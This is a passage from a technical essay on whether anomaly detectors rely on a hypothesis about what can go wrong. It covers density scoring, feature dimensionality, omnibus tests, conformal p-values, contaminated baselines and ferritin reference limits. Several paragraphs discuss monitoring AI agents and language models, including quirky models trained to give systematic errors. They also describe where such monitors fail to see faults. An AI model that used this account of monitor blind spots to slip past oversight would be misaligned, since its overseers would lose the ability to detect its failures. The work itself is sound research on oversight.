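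That is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that a detector catches only what its designer half expected, but less so for premise 2. The network's random features were functions of columns that someone had already decided to record, and Yi and colleagues had to adjust the normalisation step to avoid losing anomalies of magnitude. People had also already identified and labelled the anomalies in such collections. The results suggest that many known kinds of anomaly can be detected from many different features, so the choice of features may matter less often in practice. Good average performance is still compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's theorems, which concern whether anything guarantees success.

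### Anomalies that normal cases could never produce

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath accept the mathematics but deny that it explains the failure on house numbers. They argue that one would never expect to draw a house number from the distribution of animal and vehicle pictures. If so, the true density of a house number is zero. A change of description divides that density by some slope, which still gives zero, so no such change can make a house number look normal, and density scoring with a perfect model would catch every one. On this view, the models fail because they estimate the density badly.

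They show how small the error could be using an example with a million possible normal pictures, each with a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 possible anomalous pictures, each with a probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the normal pictures to the anomalous ones, each normal picture has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each anomalous picture has a probability of 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. The model now gives every anomalous picture a higher probability than any normal one. This would be hard to detect with the usual checks on a generative model, because 99% of the pictures it generates are still normal and its average log-likelihood on normal pictures has fallen only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

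In one experiment, researchers trained a density model on pictures of clothing and used it to try to detect handwritten digits. It scored 9.7%, where 50% is chance, so it nearly always ranked the digits as more normal than the clothes. They then trained the same kind of model to give clothes a high density and digits a low one. It scored 100%, and its log-likelihood on clothes barely changed, from −1,550 to −1,562. This is good evidence that such models can rank the digits correctly. But the researchers achieved this by showing the model the digits, and nobody can show a model examples of a failure that no one has thought of.

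Le Lan and Dinh's two propositions apply only where the normal density is positive. If Zhang and colleagues are right about supports, density scoring therefore avoids both propositions, but only when it is used to detect failures that normal operation could never produce. Zhang and colleagues are clear that some restriction of this sort is necessary, because they also prove that no test can beat chance against every possible alternative. Their defence is an example of the weak relocation claim, since it turns the assumption about what can go wrong into an assumption about supports, which is at least clear.

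Le Lan and Dinh answer that the assumption of non-overlapping supports may well be false. If every pixel has even slight Gaussian noise, every possible picture has some positive density, including a picture of a house number. Zhang and colleagues reply, in effect, that overlapping supports would have two odd consequences: no method could separate the two sets of pictures perfectly, and a wrong model could beat a right one. They demonstrated the second by treating one trained model as the truth and celebrity faces as the anomalies. A poorly trained copy scored 98%, while the true model scored 96%. Both consequences are still possible, and real detectors do make errors.

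Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption of separate supports is untestable. If the engineer has looked at 10,000 normal X-rays and found none of a certain kind, she can be 95% confident that such images make up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the normal ones. More images would lower that figure but never bring it to zero, and relabelling can change any density above zero.

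## Whether one detector can cover every kind of anomaly

A designer who worries that her features catch some failures better than others might try to avoid choosing, by recording everything about a case that anyone knows how to measure and flagging whatever is unusual in any respect. If that worked, premise 3, that no choice catches all departures equally well, would apply only to detectors with too few features.

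Normal cases are also unusual in some respects, and this happens more often when more properties are considered. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) compare the designer to an explorer who ranks the stones in a mine from most to least anomalous. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. As the explorer counts more properties, an extreme value in any one of them raises a stone's rank less.

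### What each extra feature costs

Suppose the detector has d features. Among normal cases each feature follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, independently of the others, which statisticians write as N(0, I). An anomaly is just like a normal case except that one feature is higher by an amount Δ. Reiss and colleagues use density scoring, and in this model the density depends only on how far a case lies from the centre. The detector therefore flags a case when its squared distance from the centre is too large:

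r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

The square of a standard bell-curve variable has mean 1 and variance 2. For normal cases, r² therefore has mean d and variance 2d. For an anomaly, the first term becomes (x₁ + Δ)², which has mean 1 + Δ² and variance 2 + 4Δ², so r² has mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ². (The paper's text gives this mean as 2d + Δ², which is a slip. If it were true, anomalies would get easier to find as the designer added features. The integral in the proof has the correct value.)

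The anomaly adds a fixed amount, Δ², to r², while the standard deviation of r² among normal cases is √(2d) and grows with every feature. When d is large, r² roughly follows a bell curve, and a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The anomaly slides that curve to the right by Δ²/√(2d) standard deviations. The height of the curve at the threshold is 0.103, so

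detection rate ≈ false-alarm rate + 0.103 × Δ²/√(2d)

A detector that flagged 5% of all cases at random would catch 5% of the anomalies. The second term is the gain over that, and it shrinks as one over the square root of d. For a shift of three standard deviations and a 5% false-alarm rate, the exact figures are:

| Number of features | Detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
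| 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% |

(The approximation is good only for large d. At 100 features it gives 12%.)

Getting back to 85% would require a shift of about 6.7 standard deviations with 100 features and nearly 20 with 10,000. The required shift grows roughly as the fourth root of d because the gain depends on Δ²/√d. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found the same rate for tests designed to maximize worst-case performance over d dimensions of alternatives.

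### Other ways to combine the same features

A detector with 10,000 features may still be useful, because r² is only one way to combine them. Reiss and colleagues remark that they lose no generality by putting the whole shift in one feature. That is correct for r², which depends only on distance, but other scores respond differently to a shift in one feature and a shift of the same total size spread across all of them. With 100 features, a total shift of 3 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rates are as follows.

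| Score | One feature is 3 higher | All 100 features are 0.3 higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance from the centre | 16% | 16% |
| Largest single feature, ignoring sign | 35% | 8% |
| Average of all features, ignoring sign | 6% | 85% |

The squared distance performs equally poorly in both columns. Each of the other two scores does better than it on one kind of anomaly and worse on the other. So a designer who has measured everything still has to choose how to combine the measurements, and that choice makes some failures easier to detect than others.

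She could also hedge by running all three scores and allowing each a third of the false alarms. She would still catch at least 73% of the evenly spread shifts and at least 23% of the concentrated ones. This modest loss in detection spares her from having to choose one score, which weakens premise 3 considerably for anyone with a short list of patterns to cover. But 100 features can produce many more than three patterns. Half the features might rise while the other half fall, in an enormous number of combinations, or two features might keep their usual values but lose their usual relation to each other. As she adds patterns, each one's share of the false alarms soon becomes tiny.

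### Experiments with richer features

Reiss and colleagues first tried the idea on the Pima data, a standard set of medical records with eight attributes per patient, including glucose, insulin and age. They treated healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies, and scored each patient by the distance to the nearest healthy patients. They added attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Performance rose up to four attributes, then fell with each further one, and was worst with all eight. This illustrates the trade-off, but ranking the attributes by relevance requires knowing which patients have diabetes. A designer facing an unknown failure could not have known to stop at four.

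They then tested three collections of pictures: one of cars seen from different directions, one of faces with different expressions (the Radboud Faces Database, or RaFD), and one of celebrities (CelebA). In each experiment, one value of some attribute, such as one expression, counted as normal and every other value as anomalous. They took features from large neural networks and scored each picture in two ways. The first score was the picture's distance to the nearest normal pictures. The second came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the same features but trains on labelled anomalies as well as normal cases. The table gives results for DINO, a network that learned from unlabelled photographs. Chance is again 50%.

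| What made a picture anomalous | Distance to normal pictures | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model of car (Cars3D) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Another angle of elevation (Cars3D) | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Another person (RaFD) | 100% | 100% |
| Another facial expression (RaFD) | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Another hair colour (CelebA) | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| Another beard style (CelebA) | 60.6% | 94.2% |

The probe identified expressions and beards well, so the information was in the features, but the distance score made little use of it. Reiss and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features. That fits their model, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The probe was trained on labelled anomalies, which would help it with any number of features. A change of expression may also alter DINO's features only slightly, which in the formula would be a small Δ rather than a large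 d.

Another experiment tested what happens when a designer guesses which attribute matters. The researchers fine-tuned a network to classify normal pictures by one attribute, then used its features to look for anomalies. When the anomaly was an unfamiliar model of car, the best of four unguided methods scored 87.9%. A network guided towards car models scored 96.8%, while one guided towards the direction of view scored 67.1%. A wrong guess did not always lower the score. When the anomaly concerned beards, a network guided towards hair style scored 64.9%, slightly above the best unguided result of 63.1%.

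There is also evidence in favor of richer features. Hoshen's *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures rose from around 65% to nearly 99% in five years, mostly because the networks that supply the features improved. It also describes a detector that used features from a general-purpose protein model, treated human proteins as normal, and distinguished virus proteins from them with a score of 98.7%. Yi and colleagues' good results in 2026 with random, untrained networks also came from features that nobody had selected for relevance. These results are consistent with the formula. A new representation improves detection if it raises Δ² by more than it raises √d, and networks that have learned to tell objects apart do this when the anomaly is a new kind of object. A newer network could do the same for facial expressions. The theorem doesn't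 rule this out, because it concerns how much detection suffers when the added features are unrelated to the anomaly.

Hoshen draws a stronger principle from the same theorem, that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. That seems too strict, because adding one more feature to a detector with 100 hardly weakens it. His practical advice is easier to accept. For security cameras, he recommends features that describe the type of object, its speed and the pose of any person, since a designer can reasonably expect trouble to show up in one of these. A simple detector of this kind got the best results on three popular video datasets. For scientific discovery, he says, nobody has good grounds for such a list, because discoveries are often entirely unexpected. An engineer who worries about unconceived failures has much the same difficulty choosing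 features.

### Tests that detect any difference eventually

Statisticians had tests for "something else" long before neural networks. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could have come from a stated distribution. Several of these tests are consistent against every fixed alternative, which means that if the true distribution differs from the stated one in any way, the detection rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. They are often called omnibus tests, and they appear to refute premise 3.

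The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the best-known test for any departure from a stated distribution. For each value t, it compares the share of the sample below t with the share that the stated distribution predicts, and its score is the largest gap it finds. If the stated distribution is wrong, there is a real gap at some t. The random error in the observed shares shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so a large enough sample will reveal the gap even if nobody specified in advance where to look.

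Density scoring misses a sensor jammed at zero, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can catch it. If every reading is zero, the sample's cumulative share jumps from 0% to 100% at a point where the stated distribution has reached 50%, leaving a gap of one half. At a 5% false-alarm rate, seven readings are enough for that gap to trigger an alarm. With a single reading, the test is identical to the rule that flags values more than 1.96 away from zero, so it misses the jammed sensor. Because the test's guarantee applies to samples, it is useful against a failure that affects many cases in the same way, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a single X-ray.

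A consistent test also has no fixed sample size that is enough for every anomaly. Suppose the stated distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true density is 1 + sin(2πkx), which has k ripples. The average squared difference between the two densities is one half for every k. But the ripples cancel out in the cumulative distributions, so the largest gap between those is only 1/(πk), and the number of readings the test needs grows roughly as k². It needs on the order of ten readings for one ripple, a thousand for ten ripples and a hundred thousand for a hundred. Someone who knew k could instead average sin(2πkx) over the sample, and would need about the same small number of readings for any k.

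Kernel two-sample tests extend the idea to cases with many features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are. The test compares the average similarity within each of two samples with the average similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, such as a bell curve applied to the distance between cases, these averages agree in the long run only if the samples come from the same distribution. The test is therefore consistent against every alternative, but someone has to choose the width of the bell curve, and the test needs a lot of data to detect differences on scales much finer than that width.

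In their standard form, these tests also treat the observations as independent draws, so "every alternative" means only every alternative distribution of a single draw. The penny that alternates between heads and tails has the correct distribution for a single toss, so a statistician can catch it only by treating pairs of tosses as the observations, which is a choice of features.

### How much power there is to share out

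Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, shows that the preference for some alternatives over others is not a peculiarity of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. He considers departures from the stated distribution in many directions at right angles to each other, as the ripples with different k are. Take a false-alarm rate α, and for each direction find the largest difference between the test's detection rate and α for departures up to a size K. Square these differences and add them up over all the directions. For any test,

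sum of squared differences ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

Janssen measures the size of a departure, K, relative to what a sample of the given size can reveal. At K = 2 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test for one known direction has a detection rate of 64%. For any test with that false-alarm rate, the squared differences between its detection rate and 5%, summed over all directions, can total at most 0.05 × 0.95 × 53.6, or about 2.55. A detection rate of 55% in one direction adds 0.5², or 0.25, to this sum. So no test can reach 55% in more than ten directions, however many there are, and in nearly all the others its detection rate must be close to 5%.

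The limit of ten holds for every sample size. The test can still be consistent, because K depends on the sample size. As the sample grows, a given departure counts as larger and eventually falls outside the range where the limit applies. But there are always smaller departures that the omnibus test would almost always miss and that a test aimed at them would often detect. Janssen adds that these results are no surprise to statisticians, and that users should find out which departures the tests in their software detect best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is, roughly, most sensitive to a shift of the median. The ripple examples fit this: the density with one ripple puts 82% of cases below the middle of the interval, while the density with two ripples does not move the median.

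Jerzy Neyman's smooth test, introduced in 1937, checks a chosen number of components of the departure from the expected distribution. Some statisticians thought they could do better with a data-driven version, in which a rule picks that number from the sample. Inglot and Ledwina (1996) proved in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity* that, for a large set of alternatives, such a test is in the limit as efficient as the best test aimed at the true alternative. They concluded that data-driven tests, unlike the classical ones, "are indeed omnibus tests".

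Janssen replies that this result depends on what is held fixed in the limit. The proof lets the false-alarm rate go to zero and considers departures that are large relative to the sample. If the false-alarm rate stays at, say, 5% and the departures are of the size his own bound covers, these data-driven tests behave like a test aimed at their first component. They then detect anything at right angles to that component only 5% of the time, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does better there. He still recommends data-driven tests, as long as the rule does not always select a single component when the data are normal. He adds in his 2003 paper that no adaptive test is superior overall.

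### A universal test that nobody can run

In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf proved that there is a test that covers, in a definite sense, every pattern a computer could check for. It applies to a single long sequence, such as the tosses of one penny, so it also doesn't require assuming that observations are independent draws from some unknown distribution.

The universal test divides its false-alarm budget among a list of all the tests that a computer program could carry out on a sequence of tosses. The first test gets half of the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The shares add up to no more than the whole budget, so the combined test has an acceptable false-alarm rate. It flags every sequence for which some test on the list finds strong enough evidence, and tests later on the list need stronger evidence. For example, a fair penny alternates perfectly for 100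 tosses with a probability of one in 2⁹⁹. If the total budget is 5%, the universal test flags that sequence as long as the test for alternation is among the first 94 on the list. If it is number 1,000, the penny has to alternate for 1,006 tosses.

The universal test therefore detects any pattern that some program can detect, but after a delay that depends on the pattern's position on the list. The delay is constant for each pattern, so it hardly matters over an endless sequence, but with only 100 tosses it can determine whether the test detects the pattern at all. The order of the list depends on the programming language used to write the tests (the "reference machine"). "Alternates" may be a short word in one language and require a long definition in another. Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen" would presumably write a different list from ours.

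No one can compute the result either. A program could work through the list and raise an alarm when a test detects a pattern, but it could never finish and report that a sequence has no patterns. The test also requires knowing the distribution of normal data exactly, which is possible for a fair penny but not for X-rays. General-purpose compression programs, like the one used as a background in the previous section, are practical substitutes, since a sequence with a pattern usually has a shorter description. But each program finds only the kinds of pattern its programmers designed it to find.

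### What a detector can learn from normal cases alone

So far we have assumed that the distribution of normal cases is known. A designer usually has only a sample from it, and hopes that a detector trained on more and more normal cases will become as good as possible. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when this hope is justified. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with a distribution of normal cases and a distribution of anomalies. They call detection learnable for the collection if a single training method, which uses only normal cases, has an expected error that approaches the lowest achievable one in every situation as the sample grows.

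If the collection contains all possible situations, detection is not learnable. For example, suppose normal cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and make up 40% of future cases. The best rule is to flag everything below 0.5 if all the anomalies fall there, and everything above 0.5 if they all fall above it. Each rule has an error of 20% in the situation it suits and 80% in the other. The training data contain no anomalies, so they are the same in both situations, and a larger sample would not show which rule to use. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove a similar result for detectors that only rank cases, so the problem does not come from the choice of threshold.

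In that example the anomalies have the same values as some normal cases. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath avoided this problem by assuming that anomalies never take values that normal cases can take. Fang and colleagues show that this assumption is not sufficient either, at least for the limited families of rules that ordinary neural networks can express. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it is insufficient with any family of rules, even if the sample needed may differ from one situation to another. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper, which proposed a condition on the complexity of the rules for detection to be learnable. The assumption is insufficient because a finite sample always leaves gaps. If a designer has seen 1,000 normal values between 0 and 1, the values in between may also be normal,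 or normal cases may take only a billion separate values, with anomalies between them. The 1,000 values would look much the same either way.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection becomes learnable for separate distributions if there are only finitely many possible cases and the family of rules is rich enough. Digital pictures meet the first condition, but the method that always works is to memorise every normal picture and flag all others. This is impractical because even a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. They also show that if designers know the normal cases follow one of a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single rule is close to the best possible for the normal cases and for every kind of anomaly allowed with them. They conclude that nobody should expect "a universally working algorithm".

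Garov and Chaudhuri look for conditions that a designer might actually believe. One is that anomalies lie more than a known distance τ from every normal case. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training case and flag the rest. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the sample fills the normal region. Another condition is that the density of normal cases, or of anomalies, cannot change faster than a known rate. The density of each kind must be zero where the other kind occurs, so this limit keeps most of the probability of one kind away from the other. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, one sample size is enough for every situation that meets the conditions.

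These guarantees hold even for failures that nobody has thought of, if they satisfy the condition, so a designer can cover a very large class of unknown anomalies without listing them. But the distance τ has to hold in the features she chose, and the number of features matters here as it did for r². Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, normal cases can occur anywhere in that range, and τ is 0.1. With two features, at least 32 training cases are needed for every point in the normal region to be within τ of a training case. With ten features, the minimum is nearly four billion.

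## How the choice of baseline decides what counts as normal

Garov and Chaudhuri's detector accepts any case that is close enough to a training case. If one of the training X-rays came from a faulty scanner, the detector will accept later images with the same fault, and better features won't help if they place the faulty images close together. So the choice of baseline matters too, although part of what a baseline provides doesn't require any view about failures.

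### What a baseline guarantees

In the first section, the engineer set aside 1,000 normal X-rays and put the threshold where ten of them exceeded it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an exact version of this procedure. It needs n reference cases that played no part in fitting the score. The conformal p-value of a new case is

p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

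and the detector flags the case if p is no larger than the false-alarm rate the user has chosen. With 1,000 reference cases and a rate of 1%, it flags a case if at most nine reference cases score as high.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 reference cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, whatever the distribution is. Under exchangeability, a new normal case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/1,001, just under 1%, and ties can only lower that chance.

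This argument does not depend on the features or on what might go wrong, so the guarantee holds for any score, even one that assigns numbers at random. A random score would flag 1% of normal cases and also 1% of failures. The guarantee does not cover how many failures are detected, because only normal cases are exchangeable with the baseline.

The guarantee is also an average over the baselines the engineer might have collected. By a formula that Bates and colleagues use, about one in twenty baselines of 1,000 cases gives an actual false-alarm rate above 1.57% when the target is 1%. They offer a correction for users who want more assurance about their own baseline, but it detects fewer anomalies. Sharing a baseline also makes errors on different cases correlated. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into a single test, assumes that they are independent. If there are three times as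 many new cases as reference cases, and both numbers are large, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% when it should be 5%.

### Failures that are already in the baseline

Suppose a fault gives an X-ray a higher score than any normal image, and a detector with a 1% threshold flags a new image only if fewer than ten of its 1,000 reference images score at least as high. If the reference images are all clean, the detector always catches the fault. But if 20 of them already have the fault, a new faulty image must rank in the top ten of the 21 faulty ones, so the detector catches it 10 times in 21. If the fault always produces exactly the same score, as a jammed sensor might, all 20 tie with the new image and the detector never catches it.

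| Faulty images among the 1,000 | Detection rate if their scores vary | Detection rate if their scores are identical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% |

The false-alarm guarantee still holds. With 20 faulty images at the top, no normal image can reach the top ten, so there are no false alarms. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that contamination lowers the false-alarm rate whenever the failures in the baseline tend to score higher than normal cases. Its bound also implies that 20 failures in 1,000 could raise a 1% rate only to about 1.02%, even if they all had low scores. So an engineer who worried only about excess false alarms would have no reason to suspect her baseline. A rate well below 1% would be a clue, but to measure it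 she would need images she knew were normal.

Bashari and colleagues compared contaminated baselines with clean ones on six image datasets, at a target of 1%. The detector with the clean baseline caught 1.17 times as many anomalies when the contamination was 1%, 1.55 times as many at 3%, and 1.96 times as many at 5%. Both detectors used the same score, so the difference came from the threshold alone.

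Contaminating the baseline can harm the ranking of cases less than it harms a strict threshold. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) monitored AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers, using successful runs as the baseline. One score measured how far a run's text was from the baseline average, and another measured the same distance for the model's internal activations. When the researchers added failed runs to the baseline, up to 30%, the chance that the text score ranked a failed run above a successful one fell from 85.7% to 75.3%. For the activation score, that chance barely changed. A plausible reason is that a few bad cases move an average only slightly, while a 1% threshold on 1,000 cases depends entirely on the ten highest scores.

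Medical laboratories have had this problem with ferritin, a protein that stores iron. A low level in the blood suggests iron deficiency, and laboratories commonly set the lower limit of normal so that 2.5% of a reference population falls below it. If 10% of that population is iron-deficient and has the lowest levels, three quarters of the deficient people will count as normal. *Reference Intervals for Serum Ferritin in Older Adults* cites a systematic review which found that limits had been too low partly because researchers had not accurately identified people at risk of deficiency in their reference populations. According to *Iron deficiency without anemia*, many laboratories still use limits of 10 to 15 ng/mL. When one health system replaced its limits of 10 for women and 22 for men with 30 for everyone, diagnosis improved significantly. Iron deficiency is a familiar condition, so even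 a known failure can evidently end up in a baseline.

### Harmless cases that the baseline leaves out

A baseline can also be too narrow. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) considers a developer who collects harmless prompts from a selected group of people as a baseline for detecting prompts designed to make a language model misbehave. Harmless prompts from other people may look different. If they do, they are not exchangeable with the baseline, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies.

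Suppose the engineer's baseline contains 950 X-rays of adults and 50 of children, and every child's image scores higher than every adult's because children are smaller. She then uses the detector at a hospital where half the patients are children. A new normal image of a child is flagged if it ranks in the top ten when added to the baseline's 50 images of children, which happens about 20% of the time. Normal images of adults are not flagged, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 10%, ten times the rate she asked for.

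If she knows how the population has changed, she can correct for it by weighting each case by its group's share of cases at the new hospital divided by that group's share of the baseline. A child's image gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and an adult's gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The p-value becomes the weight of the new case plus the weights of the reference cases that score at least as high, divided by the total weight of all 1,001. The detector now flags a child's image only if it outscores all 50 children in the baseline. That happens once in 51 times, which brings the overall rate back to about 1%.

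Weighting works only if every kind of case that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in the baseline, a condition stated in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). If the baseline contained only adults, there would be no children's images to give more weight to, and the detector would flag every child. The engineer also has to know that age is what changed. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values to check such a correction, and treats an extreme value as evidence that the weights are inaccurate or that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, though the engineer can't tell from the extreme value which of these has happened.

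Adding more kinds of normal case also makes some failures harder to detect. Suppose a wrong setting on the scanner gives some adults' images the same scores as children's. The detector would catch all of these images if the baseline included no children. With the baseline that includes 50 children, it catches about 20%, and weighting reduces this to 2%. The arithmetic is the same as for a baseline with 50 faulty images, because the formula only counts high scores, whether they come from a harmless minority or a fault. Whoever counts children's images as normal therefore makes the detector miss most cases of this fault, probably without meaning to.

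She can avoid some of this by keeping a separate baseline for each group, so that the detector compares adults only with adults. Naagarajan and Streif's results give some support for this. Their text score ranked failed runs above successful ones 55.1% of the time when they pooled airline and retail runs, but 69.4% of the time among airline runs and 61.2% among retail runs. Separate baselines are smaller, though. With 50 children in the baseline, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so the detector could never flag a child at the 1% level. Someone must also decide which groups get their own baseline, which is much like choosing another feature.

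Ferritin limits involve the same trade-off. *Establishment and Validation of Serum Ferritin Reference Intervals* warns that if the upper limit is too low, doctors may order needless tests for women whose ferritin has risen harmlessly after menopause, while limits that are too broad may delay diagnosis. It adds that many Chinese laboratories use limits that manufacturers derived from foreign populations.

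In AI safety research, a narrow baseline may be unavoidable, because people can check a model's answers on easy questions but not always on hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reproduces this limit in its test. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then measured how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both groups are equally hard, so this is a fair test of whether the detector ranks Bob's questions as more anomalous. But a user who set a threshold on the easy questions could get false alarms on Alice's hard ones merely because they were hard.

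### Whether a clean baseline requires a list of failures

Methods that look for unusual processes inside a model also need a baseline. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) assumes that the user has a trusted set of cases "on which the model is known to behave normally". If people established this by checking each case for every fault they could think of, the set may still contain a failure nobody thought of, and the detector will treat that failure as normal. In that case, the critics are right that the catch-all hypothesis has moved into the baseline.

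People can also certify cases by their results. Naagarajan and Streif counted a run as successful if it left the airline's or shop's database in the correct final state, which requires no list of the ways an agent can fail. The 64 successful runs out of 660 formed the baseline. But an agent that revealed another customer's booking and still reached the right state would count as normal, because the check covers only the database. The method also requires a system that succeeds fairly often. Of the models they tried, only Llama-3.1 succeeded often enough at this task to supply a baseline.

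Doctors can also check ferritin limits against the physical effects of low iron. *Clinical thresholds for diagnosing iron deficiency* used 64,443 test results from children's health records to find the ferritin level at which red blood cells begin to show the effects of too little iron. Anaemia from iron deficiency began to appear at about 10 µg/L, and limits based on percentiles were generally lower. This method relies on knowing that the body uses iron to make red blood cells, rather than on having a reference population free of deficiency.

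Inspection can also clean a baseline. Bashari and colleagues had the 50 highest-scoring reference cases labelled and removed only the real anomalies. With 3% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised detection to 1.52 times the contaminated level, close to the 1.55 times achieved with a perfectly clean baseline. Removing the highest-scoring cases without inspecting them raised the false-alarm rate to 2.7%, because it also removed unusual but normal cases, which made the baseline too narrow. Labelling 50 random cases and using only the normal ones as the baseline detected nothing, because a baseline that small cannot produce a p-value below 1%.

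In these experiments the labels were already known. In practice, an engineer would have to recognise a fault when she saw it, which is easier than imagining it beforehand. A radiologist looking at a strange X-ray may notice something nobody had thought to list. But she will see the image only if its anomaly score ranks it near the top, and even then she may find nothing wrong with it.

### A bound on contamination

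Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that the baseline doesn't have to be clean. In the example with 1,000 images and a 1% threshold, the detector still caught every new fault when the baseline contained nine faulty images. That is true whatever the nine faults are, provided that the new fault outscores every normal image. The engineer therefore needs to know only that fewer than ten of her images are faulty, which is much weaker than a list of faults. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano relies on a similar bound, on how often a model does well in training for bad reasons.)

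She can't get such a bound from the data alone. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) use Scott and Blanchard's pair of samples, one clean and one that may contain anomalies. The difference between the samples can show that at least a certain share of the second is anomalous. But they prove that, unless there are only finitely many possible cases, no useful upper limit on that share holds for every distribution. Anomalies may be so similar to normal cases that no finite sample reveals them. If an engineer compares her baseline with one from another hospital and finds no difference, both baselines may have the same fault.

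A bound must therefore come from something else, such as an inspection. If the engineer examines 300 randomly chosen reference images and finds no fault, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% have a fault she would recognise. If she recognises only half of all faulty images, the limit on all faulty images doubles to about 2%, which is enough to halve the detection rate in the example. If nobody has thought of a fault, she cannot say what share of the images with it she would recognise, but she can try to raise that share by asking several radiologists to examine each image, or by following the patients for a year to see who turns out to have had pneumonia.

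With a bound on contamination and a clean baseline, one can even guarantee a detection rate, which the conformal method doesn't do. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume a clean sample and a mixed sample in which a share a of the cases are anomalies. Their method rests on a subtraction:

detection rate = [share of mixed cases above the threshold − (1 − a) × share of clean cases above it] / a

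Suppose 6% of the mixed cases and 2% of the clean ones are above the threshold, and 5% of the mixed cases are anomalies. The detection rate is then (0.06 − 0.95 × 0.02)/0.05, or 82%. If the engineer assumes 10% are anomalies, to be safe, the formula gives 42%, so she will lower the threshold and accept more false alarms than necessary. If she assumes 4.2%, it gives 97%, and she will trust the detector too much.

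Liu and colleagues suggest taking the upper limit on a from knowledge of the field, earlier data or an inspection of some of the cases. Their example is biologists who classify freshwater insects and have a reasonable idea of how many specimens belong to species missing from their training data. If 5% of the mixed cases are anomalies, their theorem requires about 1.3 million cases in each sample to guarantee with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is within five percentage points of the target. If 1% are anomalies, it requires about 35 million. The theorem also assumes that future anomalies will come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so, like Scott and Blanchard's method, it does not cover kinds of failure that have yet to occur.

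When a failure is new, the date of the baseline data may be better evidence than an inspection that the baseline is free of it. X-rays taken before a scanner's software update cannot contain faults that the update introduced, so the engineer can exclude those faults by using older images, without having to imagine what they are. The resulting baseline is narrower, however, because it also lacks every harmless change since then. Dates don't help with a failure that was there from the start. If the pneumonia model learned in training to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of the disease, the images on which it passed its tests may all be cases of the failure.

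## Whether choosing what to measure means holding a hypothesis

An engineer who counts children's X-rays as normal makes one kind of scanner fault harder to detect, although she has probably never thought about that fault. According to premise 4, she still relies on a view, stated or not, of what could go wrong. That description is odd unless choosing what to measure already means holding a hypothesis about failures.

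Statisticians argued over nearly the same question from the 1930s to the 1950s. A test statistic, the quantity that a test measures, plays the same role as a detector's score. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson held that a statistician can justify a choice of statistic only by naming the alternative hypotheses the test is meant to detect. R. A. Fisher held that statisticians first choose a statistic from experience of what has worked, and arrive at alternatives through it.

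### Why Neyman and Pearson wanted alternatives

*On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) begins with a disagreement between two French mathematicians about stars that appear close together. The usual way to test whether such stars form a real group is to pick some characteristic, such as their angular distances, and calculate how probable it would be if the stars were scattered by chance. Joseph Bertrand thought that no test of this kind could be reliable, and asked how anyone could define an oddity that chance could not produce. Émile Borel thought the method could succeed if the chosen characteristic was in some way remarkable.

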